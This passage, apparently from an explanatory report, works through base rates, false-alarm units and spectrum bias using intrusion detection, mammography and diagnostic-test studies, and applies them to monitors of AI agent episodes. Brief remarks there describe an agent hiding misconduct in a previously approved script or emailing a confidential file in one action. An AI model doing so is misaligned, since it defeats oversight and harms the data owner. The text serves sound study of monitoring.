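The top two rows can describe the same detector only if its false flags come in blocks of ten, as the records of an intrusion do. If the false flags are scattered, nearly every one lands in a different event, so the false positive rate per event is 10⁻⁴ and the bottom row applies. The detector would then need a false positive rate of one in a million records to give the officer only one false alarm a day. At 10⁻³ per record, two of the officer's 1,002 alerts would be real, or 0.2%, compared with Axelsson's 2% (own calculations).

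Axelsson knew about this difficulty. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he wrote that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and that a fuller study would use different units for different detectors and kinds of intrusion. An intruder who works for a week under a stolen identity could affect far more than ten records. Changing the unit does not solve the officer's problem with false alarms, since counting them record by record makes it worse. But it does mean that Axelsson's well-known requirement, a false positive rate below one in 100,000, is ten times stricter for records than it looks.

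### What the officer will put up with

The frequencies in the calculation are assumptions, which Axelsson calls subjective. With one intrusion a day instead of two, the perfect detector's precision would drop from 67% to 50% (own calculation).

Axelsson also guessed that people would start ignoring the system once about half of all alarms were false, although nobody had tested this in computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system by then. He therefore thought a limit of 100 false alarms a day was too high. One officer might have time for 100 alarms, but if only two in 102 were real, he expected that nobody would care about the next one.

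Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran part of the missing experiment. They asked 52 volunteers from a university to decide which simulated alarms to escalate. Each alarm was about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The second group took about 40% longer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they escalated, but the median precision of their escalations was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second.

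Most of the drop in precision comes from the lower base rate rather than from false alarms clouding people's judgement. Even if the second group had judged each alarm as well as the first, its precision would have fallen to about 39% because it saw fewer real alarms (own calculation). The two groups made nearly the same share of correct decisions, 75% and 76% on average. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms burden people. The experiment couldn't test Axelsson's worry that people stop paying attention after months of false alarms, because each session lasted about an hour and the volunteers got no feedback on their decisions.

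### The DARPA tests

While Axelsson was assuming his rates, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was measuring some in tests of intrusion detectors. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded both the detectors and the tests. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the 1998 round, which used an artificial network that imitated the traffic of a small Air Force base. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of labelled data and then searched two weeks of unlabelled data for attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of attacks of kinds they had seen in training. They missed roughly half of the new attacks.

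Ten false alarms a day among about 66,000 normal network sessions is a false positive rate of 0.015%. The test data contained 120 attacks over ten days, or 12 a day. A system that caught 60% of them with ten false alarms a day would have had a precision of 42%. With Axelsson's two attacks a day, the same system's precision would have been 11% (own calculations).

Lippmann and colleagues counted attacks and false alarms in different units. They counted each attack once, however many connections it used, but counted false alarms by session. When an attacker broke into a machine or gained extra privileges on it, the attack received the highest score of any of its connections, which is the any-flag rule. An attack with three connections therefore had three chances of a high score, while a normal session had one. The advantage was probably small, because these attacks typically used only one or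 a few connections. Scans and floods could involve thousands of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, so the testers gave partial credit for them based on the share of packets a system flagged.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, wrote a long critique of the 1998 tests and a shorter one of the 1999 round. He objected to the artificial traffic because nobody had shown that it would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. He also argued that the testers couldn't simply impose the session as the unit, which should be the body of data a detector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. If a detector checks each packet separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, the unit is the packet. If it follows an exchange between two computers and decides whether the whole exchange looks like an attack, the unit is the session. The denominator of the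 false positive rate is then the number of decisions the detector made about harmless data.

This is a sensible rule for describing a single detector, but it makes detectors hard to compare. Suppose a filter throws out 990,000 of Axelsson's million records because they belong to operations that can't form part of an attack. It passes the other 10,000, including all 20 bad ones, to a detector that catches every bad record and flags one harmless record in 1,000. The detector raises 20 real alarms and about ten false ones (own calculation). Those same false alarms give a false positive rate of 10⁻³ over the records the detector examined, which is Axelsson's hopeless case, and 10⁻⁵ over all the records, which is his good case.

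Some of Axelsson's critics had also argued that filtering by protocol leaves far fewer cases to analyse and so makes a higher false positive rate tolerable. McHugh partly agreed, and applied the point to DARPA, which had set its researchers a target of 0.1% false alarms. He wrote that it was up to DARPA to specify "0.1% of what". The target would allow 66 false alarms a day if applied to the test's sessions, 100 if applied to Axelsson's events and 1,000 if applied to his records (own calculations). Axelsson had the same problem when he compared the DARPA results with his own requirement. He rescaled them from 66,000 events a day to 100,000, but he couldn't say how many audit records a DARPA event contained.

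McHugh also disliked that Lincoln Laboratory plotted the share of attacks caught against the number of false alarms per day. A daily count depends on how busy the network is, and a tester could make it as high or as low as they liked by changing the timestamps on the same data. The test traffic was light, and McHugh thought the same systems might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day on a faster network. He traced the daily count to programs that search recordings for spoken words, where a military customer had wanted to know how many alarms a listener could handle. That is a reasonable question, and the count is fair for ranking detectors that all face the same traffic, but it can't predict the workload on another network unless the tester reports how much traffic there was.

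McHugh mostly restates Axelsson on the base rate, but he adds a limit on total workload. If a detector makes a million decisions a day, five of them about real intrusions, and the operator can handle 100 alerts a day, the false positive rate has to stay below 0.0095%. Even at that limit, only 5% of the alerts would be real (own calculation), so the operator would have little reason to trust any given alert, despite having time to handle them all.

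### The same sum with more traffic

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation for a large organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. Erbacher took a false alarm figure of 0.37% from the research literature, which gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need almost 37,000 analysts.

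The estimate repeats Axelsson's point that a false positive rate that looks small in a research paper can be unworkable in practice. It depends more on the unit of analysis than his did, because it treats every flagged packet as a separate case for an analyst. If the false flags came in groups of 100 per session, and analysts judged each session once, about 370 analysts a shift would be enough (own calculation). Erbacher acknowledges that data analysed by session are less of a problem. A survey quoted in the same paper found that 64% of the alerts reaching large companies were redundant, which suggests that merging them would save a lot of work.

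Erbacher's more useful contribution is a list of what researchers mean by "false alarm rate". Some mean the share of harmless units that a detector flags. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, and a few papers use the formula for the share of attacks missed. In Axelsson's good case, the false alarm rate is 0.001% by the first definition, which he uses, and 33% by the second (own calculation). Layman and Roden use the second definition, so their "50% false alarm rate" describes a far better detector than it would in Axelsson's paper.

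### A score with the base rate inside

Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, wanted a single number that would take account of the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the base rate together. Their measure asks how much of the uncertainty about whether a unit is bad goes away once someone knows whether the detector raised an alarm. If X records whether a unit is bad and Y whether there was an alarm, the measure is

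C = I(X; Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of uncertainty. For a base rate b, it equals −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b). I(X; Y), the mutual information, is how much knowing Y reduces that uncertainty. C is 0 if the alarms carry no information and 1 if the detector makes no mistakes.

As Axelsson's argument would suggest, the measure improves more when false positives fall than when misses do. Gu and colleagues take a base rate of 10⁻⁵ and a detector that misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless units. This detector scores 0.14. Cutting its miss rate to 1% raises the score to 0.18, while cutting its false positive rate to 1% instead raises it to 0.31. Even then, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real (own calculation).

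A detector can therefore score well on this measure even if hardly anyone would bother to read its alarms. In the paper's experiment, Gu and colleagues inserted attacks into web traffic and compared PAYL, which flags packets with unusual contents, with Snort, which looks for known attack patterns. PAYL caught 10.6% of the attack packets with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Snort caught only 1.2%, but with a false positive rate of 0.00007%. PAYL scored 0.033 and Snort 0.008, so Gu and colleagues judged PAYL the better detector. At the base rate in that test, about 15% of Snort's alarms were real, compared with 0.15% of PAYL's (own calculations). PAYL scores higher because it finds nine times as many attack packets, but an officer with time for only a few dozen alarms would be better off with Snort.

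The measure takes the base rate into account, but it gives little indication of whether the alarms are worth reading, which was Axelsson's main concern. It also doesn't determine which unit to use. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the unit changes the base rate, even on the same data, and that they are not trying to solve that problem. They recommend comparing detectors on the same unit, and suggest converting packets to flows (whole exchanges between two computers) by calling a flow malicious if any of its packets is. Strasburg, Basu and Wong (2016), in *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness*, try to address the base rate and the unit together. They borrow from multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a group of items usually counts as positive if at least one item in it is. This can make detectors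 that read different kinds of data comparable, though a group with more items still has more chances of a false flag.

Gu and colleagues also offer a way to replace Axelsson's assumed base rate with an estimate. If a detector's two error rates are known from testing, the share of live units that it flags reveals the base rate:

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works well only when bad units are common. For example, at Axelsson's base rate, a detector might catch every bad unit and have a false positive rate of 10⁻³ in testing. If its false positive rate were 10% higher in live use, the formula would estimate the base rate at six times its true value. If it were 10% lower, the estimate would be negative (own calculations).

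### Waiting for another signal

Axelsson's officer judges each alarm on its own. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) instead treats the user as the unit of analysis, so the base rate is the share of hackers among users. The organisation then has to decide how long to wait after a signal before acting on it.

Waiting helps because evidence about the same user accumulates. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a hacker, and a detector flags 70% of hackers' sessions and 1% of everyone else's. After one flagged session, the chance that the user is a hacker is 6.5%. If the next session is flagged too, the chance is 83% (own calculation, assuming independent errors). Clustered errors remove this benefit, as they do with the two-flag rule for the company's coding agents. An honest employee who always works at odd hours may trip the same rule every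 night, in which case the later flags add no evidence to the first.

Ögüt and colleagues derived the best waiting time mathematically. Because that policy is often hard to put into practice, they also derived a simpler "myopic" one. In their simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the best one and did better than rules that organisations often use, including m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. A companion paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), considers the waiting time together with the detector's settings, since a more sensitive detector produces more signals.

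Of these replies, waiting comes closest to answering Axelsson, because it can raise precision without a better detector. But it works only if the intruder stays long enough to set off several alarms, and someone has to accept the damage done in the meantime. Axelsson was mainly considering quick attacks over the network by intruders the defenders had no chance to watch beforehand. If an attack lasts only ten records, the officer has to judge it on the first alarm.

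## Ten years of mammograms: false alarms per test and per woman

Doctors follow up any abnormal mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without waiting for a second abnormal result, because a tumour may grow in the meantime. A woman screened regularly for breast cancer is therefore like an episode under the any-flag rule, since one false alarm in ten years is enough to bring her back for more imaging or a biopsy.

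### From 6.5% of tests to half of women

In *Ten-year risk of false positive screening mammograms and clinical breast examinations*, Elmore, Barton and colleagues (1998) reviewed ten years of records for 2,400 women in a New England health plan, aged 40 to 69 at the start. The women had 9,762 screening mammograms, a median of four each, and 10,905 clinical examinations, in which a doctor or nurse feels for lumps. They counted a test as a false positive if its result was suspicious, was unclear or led to a request for more tests, and the woman was not diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

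*False-Positive Screening Results for Breast Cancer* (Kirchner, 1998), a summary for family doctors, reports that 631 mammograms, or 6.5%, were false positives by that rule. Among the women who had mammograms, 23.8% had at least one false positive. Elmore and colleagues estimated that this share would reach 49.1% after ten mammograms (95% confidence interval 40.3% to 64.1%). In *Mammography*, a commentary for nurses, Biedrzycki counts 50 cancers that mammograms first detected and doctors diagnosed within a year, so precision, the share of abnormal readings that were right, was roughly 7% (own calculation).

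The women in the study had between one and nine mammograms each, and the American College of Radiology objected that the ten-year figure was "merely a projection". As a rough check, the any-flag formula gives 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or 48.9%, for ten independent tests with a false positive rate of 6.5%, which is almost exactly the published estimate. The match is worse for clinical examinations. Their false positive rate of 3.7% gives 31% after ten examinations (own calculations), while Elmore and colleagues estimated 22.3%, with a range of 19.2% to 27.5%.

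If errors tend to repeat in the same women, the ten-test figure should be lower than the formula's. It is lower for clinical examinations, which may be because a harmless lump that one doctor feels is likely to be there for the next doctor too. The gap could also arise if later examinations produce fewer alarms than early ones. The mammograms show no such gap. *Predicting the cumulative risk of false-positive mammograms* (Christiansen, Wang and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed the records and counted 2,227 women with at least one mammogram. The 631 false positives therefore fell on about 530 women (own calculation), so few women can have had several.

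Agreement with the formula is only weak evidence that errors are independent. Suppose half of all women have a 3% chance of a false alarm at each mammogram and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 6.5%, and the share with at least one false alarm after ten tests drops only from 48.9% to 45.7% (own calculation). Both figures are well within Elmore and colleagues' range. Christiansen and colleagues found large differences between women. They estimated that a woman with every low-risk feature had a 4.6% chance of a false alarm by her ninth mammogram, while a woman with every high-risk feature was virtually certain to have had one. Few women can be at either extreme, and some of the features described the radiologist, such as a tendency to call mammograms abnormal.

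### Women who get a second false alarm

A better test is to compare women who have already had a false alarm with women who haven't. *Comparison of cumulative false-positive risk of screening mammography* (Jacobsen, Abraham and colleagues, 2015) gives the counts needed for this in the United States and two parts of Denmark. In the American data, 10.4% of the 3,412 women who came to their second screen after a false positive at the first had another, compared with 6.5% of the 16,368 whose first screen had raised no false alarm. At the third screen the shares were 9.7% and 5.8% (own calculations). *False-Positive Mammograms Do Not Deter Women* (Shaughnessy, 2003) summarises a Vermont study of 41,844 women, which also found that women with a false positive were more likely to have had one before.

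In *Predicting the risk of a false-positive test for women*, Njor, Olsen and colleagues (2007) tested whether false alarms in Denmark tended to recur in the same women, and concluded that successive screens were independent. Jacobsen and colleagues' later counts support this in Copenhagen, where 2.1% of women with an earlier false alarm had another at the second screen, compared with 1.9% of the rest. In Funen the shares were 1.6% and 0.9%, which looks like repetition, but the 1.6% comes from only 25 women (own calculations). Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that independence is more plausible in Europe because radiologists there compare new images with old ones more often. A radiologist who can see that a shadow was there two years ago and turned out to be harmless has less reason to raise the alarm again.

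Some women have repeated false alarms, which, at the level seen in the American data, modestly lowers the share of women who have at least one. Combining each round's false positive rate for all women gives a 47.5% chance of at least one false alarm in eight screens (own calculation). Jacobsen and colleagues' estimate, which uses only the rates among women who had not yet had a false alarm, is 43.6%. Of the 950 women who completed eight screens, 41.9% had at least one.

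Using the wrong average causes a much larger error. The false positive rate across all the American screens was 12.0%, which the formula turns into 64% over eight screens (own calculation). But more than half of those screens were a woman's first, when the radiologist had no earlier image for comparison and the false positive rate was 16.9%. At later screens the rate was roughly 5% to 7%. A woman has only one first screen, so an average taken mostly from first screens greatly overstates her risk over eight.

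The differences between countries are even larger. After eight screens, 16.1% of women in Copenhagen and 7.4% in Funen had had a false alarm. Neither the interval between screens nor the type of mammogram explained the gap with the United States. The University of Washington's *Breast cancer screening exams produce high level of false positive results* (1998), a press release on Elmore's study, reports that radiologists read 2% to 5% of mammograms as abnormal in Sweden and nearly 13% across the United States. American radiologists may have been using a lower threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal.

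All these estimates also depend on which women return for screening. *Estimating the Cumulative Risk of a False-Positive Test* (2004) criticises Elmore and colleagues for assuming that a woman's decision to drop out is unrelated to her earlier results. Applied Radiology's *False-Positive Mammography Results May Discourage Women from Future Screenings* reports an American study in which 77% of women returned after a negative result, but only 61% after a false positive that required another mammogram in six months. In the Vermont study, women with a false positive were more likely to return than those without one. It is therefore uncertain whether a false positive makes women more or less likely to return, but dropping out is probably related to earlier results.

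### Screening every year or every two years

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analyzed far more data: 2,969,055 screening examinations of 903,495 American women between 2005 and 2018. They compared digital mammography with tomosynthesis, a newer method that produces a three-dimensional image, and left out each woman's first examination. The table shows their ten-year estimates beside the formula's, with ten examinations for yearly screening and five for screening every two years.

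| | False positives per examination | At least one in ten years, by the formula (own calculation) | At least one in ten years, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, digital mammography | 8.2% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Yearly, tomosynthesis | 6.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Two-yearly, digital mammography | 9.5% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| Two-yearly, tomosynthesis | 8.5% | 35.9% | 35.7% |

With tomosynthesis, a yearly examination is less likely to raise a false alarm than a two-yearly one (6.8% against 8.5%), but a woman screened every year has twice as many examinations. Over ten years, her chance of at least one false alarm is 49.6%, compared with 35.7% if she is screened every two years. Anyone who chose the schedule with the lower rate per examination would therefore pick the one that gives more women a false alarm. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research that found the benefits of the two schedules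 are similar for most women, though some at high risk of advanced cancer may do better with yearly screening.

The published figures are all slightly below the formula's, but differences of a point or so don't show whether errors repeat. Errors that repeated a little would lower the published figures, but the two columns also don't describe quite the same women. The results for biopsies show this. Radiologists wrongly recommended a biopsy after 0.9% of yearly tomosynthesis examinations. Ten examinations at that rate could affect at most about 9% of women, even if no woman had two such recommendations, yet the published ten-year estimate is 11.2%. The published estimates come from a statistical model that fills in the examinations women didn't have and adjusts for age, breast density and how long women stayed in the data.

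Breast density affects the chance of a false alarm more than the choice of machine does. Among women in their forties who had yearly tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance of a false alarm was 31.0% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67.3% for those with extremely dense ones. That is about 3.6% and 10.6% per examination (own calculation), close to the invented 3% and 10% above.

### The right patient and the wrong spot

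All these studies count an abnormal mammogram as correct if the woman turns out to have cancer within a year. Suppose a woman has a tumour in her left breast, and the radiologist overlooks it but marks a harmless shadow in the right one. This is a hit when scored per patient, but a miss on the left and a false alarm on the right when scored per breast. When scored per lesion (an area of diseased tissue), it is one missed lesion and one false mark.

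A few such cases can noticeably raise a reader's score. In an invented test, 100 women have mammograms, and ten of them have one tumour each. Of these ten women, six have their tumour marked by the reader, two have only a harmless spot marked in the other breast, and two have nothing marked. The reader also marks one harmless spot in each of nine of the 90 healthy women (own calculations).

| | Per patient | Per breast | Per lesion |
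|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False alarms | 9 of 90 women (10%) | 11 of 190 breasts (5.8%) | 11 marks, or 0.11 per woman |
| Precision | 8 of 17 (47%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

Per-patient scoring can count a mammogram reading as correct even when the radiologist marked the wrong spot in a woman with cancer. This suits the decision whether to call her back, since the extra imaging may find the tumour anyway, but it is a poor guide to where a surgeon should cut. Scoring a monitor per episode can similarly give it credit for flagging the wrong step of a bad episode.

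The last column gives false alarms per woman because a false positive rate per lesion has no denominator. Nobody can count the places where a lesion might have been and wasn't. Free-response ROC analysis, which radiologists use for tasks of this kind, avoids the problem. Readers mark as many spots as they like and rate their confidence in each, and a mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real lesion. The curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image or per patient, as the confidence threshold falls. The number of false marks has no upper limit, so the area under the whole curve, unlike an ordinary AUC, is not a probability. One variant instead puts the share of healthy patients with at least one false mark on the horizontal axis. The area is then the chance that a lesion gets a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on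 a healthy patient, so the any-flag rule applies only to healthy patients.

When the parts of the body are fixed in advance, an ordinary AUC can be calculated with each part as a unit, but parts of the same patient are not independent. A method Obuchowski published in 1997 accounts for this by correcting the AUC's error bar, as the design effect does for a simple rate, while leaving the AUC itself unchanged. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, the Cleveland Clinic's guide to software for the method, uses an example from Obuchowski's paper in which readers scored single arteries on magnetic resonance images.

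Suppose there are m diseased arteries and n healthy ones. For each diseased artery, the method finds the share of healthy arteries that score lower, and subtracts the AUC. For each healthy artery, it finds the share of diseased arteries that score higher, and again subtracts the AUC. Adding these differences up within patient k gives one total for the diseased arteries, Dₖ, and one for the healthy arteries, Hₖ. Apart from small-sample corrections, the variance of the AUC is

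Σₖ (Dₖ/m + Hₖ/n)².

If a reader misses two diseased arteries in the same patient, both differences are negative and are added before squaring, which widens the error bar. But if a reader gives high scores to all of one patient's arteries, the diseased ones look better than average and the healthy ones worse. The two totals then partly cancel, and the error bar can be narrower than if the arteries were independent.

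### What carries over to agents

Screening and monitoring both involve repeated looks, and a false alarm at any look affects the whole person or episode. The number of looks is very different, though. At mammography's false positive rate of 6.5% per look, a monitor would flag about 97% of good episodes that are 50 actions long (own calculation, assuming independent errors).

Just as radiologists compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, a monitor could consult a record of what reviewers have already cleared. This might stop it from repeatedly flagging the same harmless build script, although an agent could then hide misconduct in a script that a reviewer had once approved.

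A screening programme sets the interval between tests in advance, so women on the same schedule have about the same number of tests, whether or not they turn out to have cancer. Episodes, however, vary in length, so a monitor checks some more times than others, and length may be correlated with misbehaviour. The ten-year figure therefore has no direct equivalent for episodes unless the tester compares episodes of similar length.

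Checking less often is also riskier with agents than in breast screening. A tumour that one mammogram misses will usually still be there at the next, so screening every two years can work. But an agent may email a confidential file in a single action, and a monitor that checks every second action has a 50% chance of catching it.

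## Medical tests tried on the very sick and the very healthy

The mammography studies counted false alarms among women who came for routine screening, so the radiologists saw the ordinary mix of clear and doubtful images. Researchers with a new test often start with an easier comparison, measuring how well it separates patients with an established diagnosis from healthy volunteers.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had looked promising at first and later proved worthless. They blamed studies with too narrow a range of patients, which can make both the true positive rate and the false positive rate look better than they are. They also blamed studies in which the person reading the test knew the diagnosis, or the person making the diagnosis knew the test result, because the test result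 and the diagnosis then agree too often.

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe an early study that found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. Researchers hoped to use CEA for diagnosis and perhaps for screening, but its accuracy "plummeted" when they tried it on people with earlier bowel cancers, other cancers and other bowel disorders. Doctors now use it only to follow patients who already have a diagnosis. One reason is that many diseases besides cancer also raise CEA, as a 1971 study of 674 hospital patients found (described in *Tumor biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and targeted therapy*).

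Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, measured CEA in 956 elderly residents of an Australian town. It was raised in 44, and within four years six of the 44 had died of cancers associated with CEA. Another 18 such cancers appeared among the 912 people with normal levels. Recall was 25% and precision was 14% (own calculations). Thomas, Fourkala and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection*, tested blood that women had given before they were diagnosed with bowel cancer. In samples from the year before diagnosis, CEA again detected 25% of the cancers, with a false positive rate of 5%.

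These studies used different laboratory methods from the early one, so the kind of patient may not explain the whole drop from 35 in 36. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Head‐to‐head comparison of the diagnostic value of fecal and serum carcinoembryonic antigen*, used the same method and controls for early-stage and late-stage patients. With a threshold that 15% of the controls exceeded, blood CEA caught 65% of late-stage bowel cancers and 40% of early-stage ones. Half of the 80 patients had late-stage cancer, so the test caught 52.5% of cancers overall. If nine in ten patients had been early-stage, it would have caught 42.5% (own calculation).

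### How much the choice of patients inflates accuracy

Researchers who compare study designs usually summarise a test's accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)].

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in a person with the disease divided by the odds in a person without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. The monitor that flagged 16 of 20 bad episodes and 9 of 180 good ones has a ratio of 76 (own calculation). To measure the effect of a design flaw, researchers divide the ratio from studies with the flaw by the ratio from studies of the same test without it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a result above 1 means that the flawed studies overestimate accuracy.

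Lijmer and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1999) made this comparison for 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Rutjes and colleagues (*CMAJ*, 2006) did so for 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. The table gives the factor by which each flaw multiplied the odds ratio, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | 1999 comparison | 2006 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3), severe cases and healthy controls only |
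| Different methods of confirming the diagnosis in different patients | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | about 1.6, not statistically significant |
| Patients not enrolled one after another as they arrived | no effect on average | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |

For a test that catches 80% of sick people and flags 5% of healthy ones, a threefold inflation could mean a study reports a true positive rate of 92% or a false positive rate of 1.7% (own calculations).

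The figure of 4.9 rests on only five studies in two meta-analyses. The design greatly exaggerated accuracy in the meta-analysis of a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, but had a much smaller effect in the one of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval around 4.9 runs from a modest underestimate to a 37-fold overestimate, so the 2006 comparison can neither confirm nor contradict the factor of 3.

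The two comparisons differ in precision partly because of their statistics. Lijmer and colleagues assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test, while Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary. Letting it vary is more realistic, so Lijmer and colleagues' interval of 2.0 to 4.5 is probably too narrow. A later analysis of 705 studies, the same number as the two collections combined, found no statistically significant effect of case-control designs (those that recruit the sick and the healthy separately), and large differences between meta-analyses.

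Other comparisons are just as mixed. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) looked at 95 meta-analyses and found that those that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those limited to realistic groups of patients (95% interval 1.16 to 8.11). In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a blood marker had an AUC of 0.90 in studies that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in studies that did not. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software that looks for dying bone in the hip, found the reverse. The odds ratio was 111 with healthy controls and 423 with controls who had other diseases, though only four studies used diseased controls, and they may have tested better software.

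Sometimes the choice of controls hardly affects a test's measured accuracy. The review *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* dropped four studies whose controls had never been suspected of having the disease, and accuracy barely changed. Xpert detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, which should be absent both in healthy people and in patients with other spinal diseases. Healthy controls inflate measured accuracy when the patients they replace would have falsely tested positive.

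### Where the missing errors were

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's errors cluster in certain patients. Many diseases have no sharp boundary with health. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood sugar reaches a set level. A slightly inaccurate measurement changes the diagnosis only for people near that level, so a study that leaves them out also leaves out most of the errors. Related conditions cause errors too. The hormone BNP rises in heart failure but can also rise in kidney failure.

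Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, report that BNP followed the same pattern as CEA. In one hospital, BNP levels in heart patients and healthy controls did not overlap. Another team then measured BNP in 126 people whose family doctors suspected heart failure. About a third had the heart weakness the test was meant to detect, and the team concluded that routine BNP tests were unlikely to improve its diagnosis.

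A constructed example shows how much a selective test set can hide. Suppose 80% of good cases are easy, and the test flags 1% of them. The other 20% are borderline, and the test flags 20% of those. The true false positive rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%,

but a tester who leaves out the borderline cases reports 1%. Suppose also that half the bad cases are blatant, and the test catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle, and it catches 45%. The true positive rate is 70%, but a tester who keeps only blatant cases reports 95%. The table shows what each selection does to precision when one case in 100 is bad (own calculations).

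| Cases in the test set | TPR | FPR | DOR | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad, all good | 70% | 4.8% | 46 | 13% |
| Blatant bad, all good | 95% | 4.8% | 377 | 17% |
| All bad, easy good | 70% | 1% | 231 | 41% |
| Blatant bad, easy good | 95% | 1% | 1,881 | 49% |

Most of the error in the precision estimate comes from leaving out the borderline good cases. Among 100,000 cases, 99,000 are good, and 19,800 of those are borderline. The borderline cases produce 3,960 of the 4,752 false alarms. A reviewer who expected half the alerts to be real would find that about one in eight was.

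Leaving out the subtle bad cases barely changes precision but hides most of the misses. The tester expects the test to miss 50 of the 1,000 bad cases, but it misses 300. This omission raises the odds ratio eightfold, while leaving out the borderline good cases raises it only fivefold. The odds ratio is therefore a poor guide to how badly a study will mislead someone who has to work through the alerts.

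The selective test set also inflates AUC, because it contains only the pairs that are easiest to tell apart. If the scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUC is 0.998 for blatant against easy cases and 0.94 for the full mix (own calculation).

For an AI monitor, a borderline good episode might be one in which an agent edits a test file because the assignment asked for new tests. If the good half of an evaluation set contains only runs that never edit a test file, a monitor can score well by flagging every such edit. The same question applies to how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose the examples for its MALT dataset of agent runs.

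### More good cases, or different ones

People often confuse the choice of cases with the ratio of bad to good cases. If the tester draws 100 bad and 100 good cases at random from the full mix above, the two rates and the AUC stay the same on average, and only precision changes. Precision is 94% in this test set, which the precision formula converts to 13% at a base rate of 1% (own calculations). But no formula can convert the 1% false positive rate from the easy cases into the 4.8% rate for the full mix, because a test set of easy cases contains no borderline cases.

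*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, describes two separate faults of case-control studies. Because these studies recruit the sick and the healthy separately, they can't be used to measure how common the disease is, and they tend to include people whose condition is unusually clear.

Usher-Smith and colleagues used a simulation to show how the mix of cases affects a test's measured accuracy. They compared two populations in which 20% of people had the disease and only the distribution of severity differed. In the first, most people lay close together on one bell curve, and the test had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, as they might if researchers recruited patients from a hospital and controls from the community, and the rates were 98% and 1%. At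 the 20% base rate, precision would be 81% in the first population and 96% in the second (own calculation).

A tester can avoid the problem by including enough borderline cases and reporting the false positive rate for each group. The test set then doesn't have to match the real mix exactly, because anyone can weight the groups to fit their own setting. For instance, if 40% of good cases are borderline, the test in the example has a false positive rate of 8.6% (own calculation).

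In practice, the base rate and the kinds of cases often change together. Sackett and Haynes give the example of a physical sign of appendicitis in more than 2,000 patients. Among patients who saw a family doctor, 14% had appendicitis, and 11% of those without it had the sign. Among patients on hospital wards, 63% had appendicitis, and 84% of those without it had the sign. The sign was useful to family doctors but worthless on the wards. Family doctors had sent patients to hospital largely because they had the sign, so the hospital received most of the false positives and few of the people the sign had correctly cleared.

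A second AI monitor that reads only what another monitor has flagged could fail in the same way if both react to the same clues. Its false positive rate on ordinary episodes would then be a poor guide to its performance on flagged ones.

### When only the positives get a second look

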